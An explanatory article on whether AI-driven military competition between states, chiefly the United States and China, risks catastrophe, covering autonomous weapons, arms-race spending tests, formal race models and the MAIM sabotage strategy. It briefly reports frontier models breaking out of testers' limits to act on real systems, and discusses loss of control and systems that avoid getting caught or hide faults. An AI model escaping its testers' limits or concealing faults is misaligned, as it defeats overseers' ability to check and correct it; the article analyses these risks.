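# Public and expert views on whether AI-driven military competition poses catastrophic risk

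## What an AI arms race is and what would count as a catastrophe

An artificial intelligence (AI) arms race is a competition in which states speed up their work on AI because they fear a rival's progress. A country that builds AI because the technology is useful, and would build it just as fast without a rival, is not racing in this sense. People who use the term usually have the United States and China in mind, and they disagree about whether it fits what the two countries are doing now.

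They also disagree about where such a competition could lead. Some think it could end in a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war that starts by mistake or an AI system that nobody can stop. Others think the danger is exaggerated, or that falling behind is more dangerous. Much of this argument depends on a few terms that people use in different ways.

### Military AI

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, who surveyed public opinion on military AI in nine countries, define it in *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) as AI systems built for armed forces or used by them. This includes logistics and office work as well as intelligence analysis, cyber operations and weapons. They sort these uses by whether the system takes a direct part in killing and by how much of the decision people hand over to it.

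Decision support is at the low end of that second scale, with software offering information or options and a person deciding. A current example is the US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, which merges data and intelligence for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, as the United States fought Iran. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. At that pace, about 340 a day, people may not have checked each target closely. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can leave a person formally in charge of a decision that the software has in effect made.

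The most autonomous weapons attack without human approval. On July 6, 2026, a small winged Russian drone flew toward a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and hit a wall, and its wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage and concluded that Russia lets AI pick the drone's final target, according to the Norwegian news report *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026). Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a person in the loop. Both accounts are based on New York Times reporting, and the finding that AI picks the target comes from one side in the war.

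Some weapons fall between these extremes. They find or track a target themselves but need a person to approve the attack. It is unclear how long people will keep that role. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will end human targeting completely.

### Competition in weapons and competition in frontier AI

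McAuliffe's "race" is a weapons competition in which armies try to field better drones or find and hit targets faster. People also use the word for the contest to lead in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Private companies build most of these models, mostly for customers who have nothing to do with war, and governments back them for economic and strategic reasons.

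The two contests have different competitors. Russia and Ukraine compete fiercely over drones, but neither leads in frontier AI. The drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia ran on a minicomputer that the chipmaker Nvidia does not sell in Russia, though Ruberry notes it is available through resale. An army can evidently field an autonomous weapon without having the world's best AI model. People who worry about weapons tend to fear a war that starts or spreads by accident, while those who worry about frontier AI tend to fear systems that escape human control.

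Still, the two contests are hard to separate. Armed forces want to use frontier models, which led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use. Both contests also require computing power. A senior Pentagon official called it "one of our biggest challenges" in Harper's report, because the military cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centers and wants secure ones of its own. The United States and China are also leading competitors in both contests.

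Researchers sometimes combine races between companies and races between governments in a single question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", which they defined as a race among "AI developers or state-like actors" for strategic or economic advantage. A severe rating alone doesn't show whether the expert was thinking of companies or governments.

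### The security dilemma

States can race even when none of them wants a war. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind.

Suppose two states, North and South, want only to be left alone. North equips its border defenses with AI that spots targets faster than its officers can. South's generals cannot inspect the software, and they know it would guide an attack just as well. So they buy their own and cut the time their officers have to approve a strike. North's generals see this and conclude that they were right to adopt AI, although both states have spent money and are now less safe.

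Two states can end up in an arms race with little hostility between them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that North and South each value mutual restraint at 4, building alone at 3, both building at 2, and holding back while the other builds at 0. If North thinks South will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 4*p* to North, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. If North is only 60% sure that South will hold back, it will build, even though both states like mutual restraint best.

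If a surprise attack would be devastating, so that being the only one to hold back is worth −4 instead of 0, North needs to be about 86% sure that the other side will hold back too. This fits the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 argument that the dilemma is worse when technology and geography favor the attacker, and when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of US practitioners by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), summarizes his argument. Offensive and defensive capabilities seem especially hard to tell apart in software. Critics doubt that anyone can measure the balance between attack and defense separately from an army's doctrine and skill.

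The model also assumes that both states are defensive. If South does plan to attack, North's buildup is prudent, and restraint would be a mistake. Much of the disagreement about AI competition is about which of these situations applies.

### Nuclear command, escalation and loss of control

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons. AI can be used in very different parts of this system, from scanning sensor data for missile launches to ordering a launch. US policy keeps AI out of launch decisions, but AI is entering the parts of the system that warn leaders and help them decide, according to the foreword to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey.

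Inadvertent escalation means that a conflict grows more violent although no government intended it to. For instance, an automated air defense system might mistake an exercise for a raid and open fire, and the other side might take this for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot correct or stop them. It can happen without a war or an enemy state. In July and August 2026, several incidents came to light in which frontier models broke out of the limits their testers had set and acted against real computer systems. The larger fear is of systems that people could not bring back under control. Some people imagine a sudden loss of control, and others a gradual one in which institutions hand over so many tasks to AI that nobody is left who understands what it does or can reverse it.

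### What counts as a catastrophe

In ordinary speech a catastrophe is harm on a very large scale. Researchers have to pick a scale, and they pick very different ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute's polls show most clearly how the same experts can seem alarmed or fairly calm depending on which of their estimates is quoted. The institute regularly polls AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts across many subjects. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of a mid-2026 poll that asked about two events. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The second event was a disaster related to AI in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. For 2050, the median expert put the chance of that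 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

Other researchers have defined catastrophe differently. The 2023 survey in the last row of the table was given to AI researchers, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the wording of its question.

| Survey | What respondents had to judge | Time span |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | The top step of a five-step severity scale: for example, over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale harm to things like democratic norms | 2025 to 2030 |
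| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | An AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | Before 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Human extinction caused by AI | Within 50 years |
| 2023 survey of AI researchers | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | None stated |

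When catastrophe is defined by death toll, the thresholds can at least be ranked. A tenth of humanity is roughly 800 million people, or 80 times the 10 million in the practitioner survey. Any event that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the larger catastrophe can't be more likely than the smaller one over the same period. Someone could consistently give 10% for the lower threshold and 1% for the higher, so two surveys with those results may reflect the same opinion.

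Economic and political harms are harder to classify. Saeri and colleagues count a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, the highest level on their scale. The Forecasting Research Institute listed the same sum alongside 50 deaths and reserved the word "catastrophe" for something vastly worse. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a plain-language summary of the Saeri study, lists ten areas of harm that experts weighed, including privacy. Saeri and colleagues concede that their examples may not be equally bad. They suggest that a lasting authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

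Another difficulty is that a catastrophe's immediate severity can differ from its effect on humanity's future, a distinction made in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). A war could kill a billion people and leave survivors who rebuild. People could also permanently lose control of their future through gradual institutional change, without any disaster. The war would meet every death threshold in the table short of extinction, while the gradual loss of control would meet none, even though it might well count as "disempowerment".

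Differences in time spans and statistics can also distort comparisons between risk estimates. A 5% risk over five years is far more alarming than a 5% risk over fifty. The median answer to the 2023 survey's question was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers, which raise a mean much more than a median. The "quarter" in "a quarter of respondents said at least 10%" is a share of people, but readers can easily mistake it for a probability.

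Well-known individuals tend to define catastrophe even more loosely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper that argues for a treaty, quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as giving a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as giving a 10 to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilization. Neither quotation specifies a death toll or a date, so they can't be soundly compared with the survey figures.

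### Four separate questions

Arguments about an AI arms race often run together four questions:

1. Is there a race?
2. Does it raise the risk of catastrophe?
3. How likely is a catastrophe?
4. What should anyone do about it?

People combine views on whether an AI arms race exists, how likely a catastrophe is, and what to do about it in almost any way. Someone may think that talk of a race between states is mostly marketing and still expect a company to lose control of its AI. Someone else may be sure that a race is on and that it has multiplied the danger by ten, but not worry much because the risk has only risen from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand. Of two people who agree that a catastrophe is fairly likely, one may call for a treaty while the other wants their own country to move faster, because a rival's victory seems to them the worse outcome.

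Researchers usually ask about one of the four and seldom about the whole chain. Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people how much they support six military uses of AI, which measures their views on what armies should do but not what they expect to happen. Other researchers ask about red lines, meaning uses of AI that states should forbid whatever the benefits. Others ask trade-off questions, which make people choose between two goods, such as safety and staying ahead of a rival. Someone who chooses safety may not think a catastrophe is likely.

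To measure how much a person thinks an arms race adds to the risk of a given catastrophe, a survey would need to ask that person how probable the catastrophe is if states race and if they do not, then take the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of slow and rapid AI progress resembles this, but it measures the effect of racing only for someone who believes that racing is what makes progress rapid. Saeri and colleagues came closer by asking experts to rate the harm from competition itself, though their question covered rivalry between companies as well as states, and a large enough financial loss would have met its threshold for harm.

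## The dispute over whether there is an AI arms race

Some people who reject the term "AI arms race" still think military competition over AI is dangerous. They object to the term because they believe it implies something false about spending or about what China wants. Others think recent Chinese procurement and American budgets show the race is real.

### Scharre's test and Horowitz's comparison

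In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defense analyst Paul Scharre applied a test that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Wallace reserved the term "arms race" for countries whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of pressure from each other, rather than for domestic reasons. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defense policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10%, sometimes reaching 20 or 25%. Other scholars draw the line elsewhere, but most look for unusually rapid growth.

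Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions for an arms race about rivalry and capability, but not the one about spending. By one outside estimate, the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7% of its budget. Private companies were investing far more, but mostly not in weapons.

This differs somewhat from Wallace's test, which looked at how fast total military spending grows. Scharre looked at AI's share of that spending, and a small share can grow very quickly. Software may also never show up in a budget the way battleships did, because an army can copy a program at almost no cost. Scharre himself says that nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships or missiles.

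He also thinks the competition is risky whatever people call it, so his disagreement with people who use the term is narrower than his title suggests. He describes the competition as a security dilemma and accepts that states could get into an "arms race in speed", in which each automates more of its forces just to keep up.

Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which made many other technologies possible, rather than to a specific weapon. Armies adopted electricity too, but people don't usually call electrification an arms race. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz argued that many countries and companies pursue such a widely useful technology, which limits the advantage of being first in most areas. If he is right, states have less reason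 to fear coming second.

People who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, reject the comparison with electric motors. They argue that AI systems may design better AI systems, which could turn a short lead into a huge one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage and that China could still develop it first. He and Horowitz probably disagree mainly about whether a lead in AI would last.

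Another objection is that a race has a finish line and AI competition doesn't. An essay in Lawfare makes this point and adds that rivals quickly copy AI knowledge. These are reasons to doubt that anyone could win an AI race once and for all, but an arms race doesn't need a finish line. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War didn't have one.

### Would the spending test give the same answer today?

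In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027, 42% more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request included $54.6 billion for an office that works on autonomous warfare, about 240 times the $225.9 million the office had the year before.

These sums are hard to compare with older ones because each source counts something different. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which criticizes the race narrative, gives the Pentagon's AI budget requests for 2021 and 2024.

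| Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $5 billion | Outside estimate of AI research and development, used by Scharre |
| 2021 | About $0.8 billion | The Pentagon's AI budget request |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | The Pentagon's AI budget request |
| 2027 | $54.6 billion | Request for the autonomous warfare office |

The apparent fall from 2020 to 2021 is almost certainly due to different ways of counting. From 2021 to 2024 the AI request grew by about 31% a year, which is above Wallace's range, but it started from a very small base.

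The 2027 figure is about 3.6% of the whole request, five times the share that Scharre found, but much of that money isn't for AI. An official quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) described a nearly identical sum, $53.6 billion, as money for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics". The office's budget also leaves out AI that the Pentagon buys elsewhere.

Wallace measures growth in total military spending, and a 42% rise is far above the 10% threshold. But $350 billion of the request depends on reconciliation, a procedure for passing budget measures outside the yearly spending bills. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that most of the autonomous warfare money also depends on it. Without reconciliation, the Pentagon would get $1.15 trillion, about 9% more than the year before, which is below the threshold even before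 subtracting inflation.

Wallace's test also requires a second country whose military spending grows abnormally fast. Beijing announced defense budget increases of 7.2% a year from 2023 to 2025, which is fast but below the threshold, though many outside analysts think the official budget omits a lot of spending. The growth must also result from rivalry. The Pentagon's budget chief justified the drone money by saying that drones are "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", which any army could have concluded from the war in Ukraine without considering China.

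Scharre could no longer dismiss American military spending on AI as too small to matter. His test still wouldn't establish an arms race, because nobody outside China has a reliable figure for what the Chinese military spends on AI.

### What China is buying

The most detailed public evidence on Chinese military AI comes from documents inviting companies to bid for work. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. They found requests for software to help commanders choose targets, tools to make and detect deepfakes, and a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away.

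Many of the requests concern American strengths. The PLA wanted AI to find US ships and submarines and to counter US satellites. This is good evidence that China is competing with a particular rival and not just modernizing.

The AI project requests published by China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) are limited evidence of a buildup on the scale of past arms races. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues, who studied the requests, couldn't tell whether the projects worked or whether the PLA adopted them. The small budgets don't show that China spends little overall, because the sample excludes classified programs and the PLA published these requests to attract companies that had never worked for it.

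The PLA also wants the AI models that Chinese companies sell to other customers. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe requests to use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles and for cyberattacks. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents over six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Horowitz's comparison is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a general-purpose model becomes military equipment when an army uses it.

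McFaul and Bresnick argue for tighter limits on selling American chips to China. They report that a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are under US export controls, in May 2025. Sixteen chips are enough for a research project but far too few to train a frontier model. McFaul and Bresnick say they can't assess how widely the PLA uses American chips.

China's best AI models are close behind America's. The Pentagon said in its December 2025 report to Congress, quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), that Chinese progress during 2024 had "narrowed the performance gap". *Two Loops*, Luong's (2026) paper for a US congressional commission on China, found that Chinese labs were working near the frontier despite a serious shortage of computing power. According to an essay for the Lowy Institute, China trails the United States, but not by years.

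A narrow gap helps to meet Wallace's condition of comparable capabilities, but it doesn't show why either country is building AI. Luong also found that most Chinese labs publish their models for anyone to download, and states in an arms race don't usually share their technology with rivals. But Luong sees open release as a way to win users around the world, which is still commercial competition.

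American policy doesn't fit an arms race either. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, even allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought it was racing for survival would be unlikely to do this. But David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, defined winning as getting the world to use American technology, and by that definition selling chips to China is a way of competing.

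### Is China racing for the same goal?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls the US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he wrote in a 2025 passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He argues that the actual race is mostly between American companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental tasks. He adds that many who warn about China stand to gain from investment or looser regulation.

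The Transformer article, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, sets out the evidence about China's aims. The AI+ Initiative, China's main national AI plan, is about using AI across the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, much as Horowitz does. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require.

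One reply is that companies' goals are better evidence of a race than government plans, because private companies build the leading models in both the United States and China. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer answers that the Chinese companies invest far less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But low spending may reflect a lack of chips and capital more than a lack of ambition.

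China could also be hiding its intentions. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not appear to be racing toward superintelligence, "at any rate in public". The possibility of a secret program is hard to weigh, because a well-hidden program would look the same from outside as no program at all.

The question of AGI matters much less for weapons. A country that only wants useful AI in its factories, hospitals and armed forces can still alarm its neighbors. The CSET evidence is compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of AGI.

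The financial motives that Ó hÉigeartaigh describes are a reason to check companies' claims about China, but they don't make those claims false. The two camps' funding also overlaps. The foundation Open Philanthropy helped pay for Scharre's article and has funded CSET, and under its new name it is Transformer's main funder.

### How belief in a race could create one

In an earlier paper, *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of both talk of an AI race and an actual race, including careless safety work and a higher risk of conflict. They acknowledged that the talk partly reflected real changes, such as China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. But exaggerated talk of a race can start one if enough people act on it.

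An arms race begins when one country believes its rival is ahead or soon will be. In 2017 China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed American technology and defense circles. Some of the alarm may have been unfounded. According to Transformer, which cites the New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

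The worried country then responds, as the United States did when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Members of Congress have also used the idea of a race to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China".

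Americans may see chip controls as a precaution, but Chinese officials can easily see them as an attempt to hold their country back. When the American plan came out during a conference in Shanghai, one Chinese participant said that its opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very difficult for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is one person's view, reported secondhand by Transformer.

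Finally, the rival responds. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. If Washington takes this as proof that it was right about China, the cycle repeats with greater intensity.

Whether beliefs can have this effect depends on what each country wants. In the earlier example of North and South, a rumor that pushed North's confidence in South's restraint below two-thirds would lead North to start building, even if South had done nothing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence has this structure, which they call a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so calmer language would not change either side's choice, and the self-fulfilling-prophecy argument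 would fail.

There is plenty of evidence that Americans believe in an AI race and have acted on that belief, but much less that China has sped up as a result. For example, the PLA's requests for AI that finds submarines are a response to the US Navy, which would worry Chinese planners even if Washington had never talked about an AI race.

The argument that American moves drive Chinese ones would have better support if China responded to an American move and gave that move as its reason, for example by pooling its computing power under state control, stopping its labs from publishing their models, or funding a secret AGI program. The argument would look wrong if Chinese military spending on AI had sped up before the American alarm began, or had grown at the same pace whether Washington was tightening or loosening its chip controls.

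Even good data on timing might not settle the question, because a country that had always meant to race could use American policy as an excuse. Outsiders currently lack the Chinese budget figures and internal records they would need to find out.

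## How a race could lead to unsafe AI

Competition can make AI more dangerous even if nobody wants an accident. Testing a system and fixing its faults take time, and a competitor that fears losing may spend less time on both. The amount of risk it takes depends on how close its rival is and how much it minds losing.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this argument mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so safety slows it down. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

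A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds the rival winning. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that North and South, the two states from the earlier example, are the only teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that North is ahead by 0.2. Once North has picked a safety level *s*, South can stay behind or overtake. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because North's AI works with probability *s* and South then gets 1 − *e*. To overtake, South has to drop its own safety to just under *s* − 0.2, and since it would get the full value of 1 if its AI worked, overtaking is worth about *s* − 0.2. South is indifferent when

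*s*(1 − *e*) = *s* − 0.2, which simplifies to *s* = 0.2 ÷ *e*.

North's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, because South would overtake it if it were any safer. North can be completely safe once its lead reaches *e*.

With an enmity of 0.8, North chooses a safety level of 0.25, the highest it can choose without losing, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If North tried a safety level of 0.6 instead, South could overtake with a safety level just under 0.4. Overtaking would be worth nearly 0.4 to South, compared with 0.12 for staying behind, so North would have to cut its own safety in response. With an enmity of 0.4, North can choose a safety level of 0.5 without losing, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%.

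The model's best-known result is that a race can become more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team that knows its rival is just behind has much more reason to skimp on safety than a team that doesn't know its position. The second team has little to gain from skimping, because it probably won't decide the race and adds risk if the team would have won anyway.

The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is high, capability decides most races, so a team gains little by skipping precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets *µ* as how hard the AI is to build compared with how hard it is to make fully safe.

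| What each team knows | *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | *e* = 0.2, *µ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 35% |

The first column of results fits the claim in the paper's abstract that danger grows as teams know more. The second column is an exception, which Armstrong and colleagues point out. When enmity is low, a team with even a small lead will choose total safety, but only if it can see that it is ahead. A weak team that can't see that its rival is also weak will cut corners unnecessarily.

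Adding competitors usually increases the risk of disaster. With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 60%, even if nobody knows anyone's capability.

### What the result depends on

Enmity in this model measures how bad people think a rival's victory would be relative to a disaster, so it depends on their view of the disaster as well as their hostility. If, compared with winning, extinction is a hundred times as bad as second place, then *e* is 0.01, and a lead of 0.01 is enough for total safety. Except in a near tie, competitors make very unsafe choices only if they think losing is almost as bad as the disaster. In practice, they might also make such choices because they don't believe the disaster could happen.

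*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a gloomier model, in which the size of the disaster doesn't affect whether states race. A catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, so neither can escape it by letting the other go first, and each bases its decision on the fear of coming second. In Armstrong's model, the size of the disaster matters because the runner-up can overtake only by adding to the risk. Whether the prospect of a terrible enough disaster would restrain a race therefore depends on whether a state thinks its own entry makes the disaster more likely, or thinks its rival will run the same risk anyway.

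Armstrong's teams also choose a safety level only once, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can speed up or pause at any time. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Even so, if AI capabilities start out level with safety research, racing forever is the only equilibrium under certain conditions, including one on how heavily the firms discount the future. It remains an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI development at its maximum speed. But these firms care only about profit, and a government might care more about its population's survival.

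None of these models can measure how dangerous a real race is, because they assume the level of danger. That assumption strongly affects the results of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models three AI labs. The paper takes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the labs follow a common rule instead of racing, the chance falls by 69 percentage points, to 5.8%. If the starting figure is 25%, coordination reduces the chance by only 21 points. The models do show that sensible competitors can end up taking risks that all of them would like to avoid.

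### From AI labs to armed forces

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors applied similar reasoning to war in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They expect armies to keep automating, in what Scharre called an arms race in speed, until people can't follow events well enough to make the decisions themselves. That could lead to an accidental war or a gradual loss of control.

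*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that rational military leaders may accept a 10% risk, even of human extinction, to avoid almost certain defeat in a war. In its example, leaders believe that more autonomous weapons would bring a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, but that going without them would bring a 99% chance of defeat. If the weapons removed all risk of defeat, accepting the 10% risk would make sense for anyone who thinks defeat is at least a tenth as bad as extinction. If the weapons lowered the chance of defeat by only 20 percentage points, defeat would have to be at least half as bad. The argument is therefore much stronger for a country that expects conquest than for one that fears a loss of influence.

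The gamble also looks worse if the enemy takes it too. If each side runs an independent 10% risk of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 19%, and neither has gained an advantage. A stronger deterrent wouldn't reduce that risk. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Hendrycks and his co-authors quote, wrote that "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents".

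They use an analogy with natural selection to explain how people might gradually lose control. Companies and armies keep the AI systems that perform best and build the next generation from them. A system that never breaks the law has fewer options than one that only avoids getting caught, so competition may favor the second kind even if nobody wants it. They conclude that failing to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

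This conclusion seems to go further than the military part of the argument supports. A drone that picks its own targets can kill the wrong people but can't take over a government. Autonomous weapons would lead to a lasting loss of human control only if armed forces used far more capable systems or depended on AI so heavily that they couldn't switch it off. The natural selection analogy is also weaker where people can inspect systems and choose which to keep, although this would be harder with a system that hides its faults.

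The argument is more direct for frontier AI and doesn't depend on anyone building a weapon. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would leave less time to work out how to make such systems reliably do what people want. It would also make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and it would encourage secrecy, so outsiders would know less about the risks.

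### Why a state might attack a rival's AI project

The runner-up in Armstrong's model can only accept defeat or cut its own safety, but a real state could also attack the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a strategy on this possibility. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

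One argument is that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. Losing control would endanger everyone's survival, while a rival that kept control might dominate every other country, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear forces. A promise to use the technology peacefully wouldn't be very reassuring, because nobody could enforce it afterwards.

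So they expect states to sabotage a threatening project before it succeeds. A state could start by spying and secretly interfering with an AI model's training, move on to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centers, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. The large data centers that frontier AI needs are expensive and hard to hide or bury. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that the United States, like China, might resort to sabotage if its rival were about to gain an insurmountable lead.

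Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. If both countries know that a bid for dominance will end in sabotage, neither has much reason to make one. Each might then accept inspections or a slower pace if the other did the same. To make the standoff safer, they recommend that states agree on which responses would follow which actions and build data centers far from cities.

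Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as both a prediction and advice, and people who doubt the prediction may still like the advice. The prediction depends on superintelligence bringing dominance, or at least on governments believing that it will. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that nuclear weapons matter more than AI here, because the winner of the AI race won't rule the world if they still deter attacks, and everyone is in danger whoever wins if AI undermines that deterrence.

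Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that China was only about six months behind when they wrote and could probably steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that self-improving AI could still turn a short lead into a huge one. Much of the disagreement is about how suddenly that would happen.

### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

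A country can't deter a project it doesn't know about. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that owed much of its success to better algorithms. A government that watches only hardware might miss a breakthrough like this. It might also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Closer spying could help, but the spies could also steal secrets that help their own country get ahead.

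Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but say it would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without their strategy. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to make the threat. The state could threaten something else, such as unrelated AI projects, but that would be much more aggressive.

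Another problem is deciding what should trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and a country could keep taking steps that are each too small to justify a war. Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research as a threshold. MIRI says this is about as late as a threshold could be and that progress toward it will probably be smooth.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections leave months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that vague threats can deter. They point out that no rival has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, though nobody knows exactly how large an attack would provoke nuclear retaliation. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice if the grid went down, while a company might automate the last part of its research without outsiders noticing.

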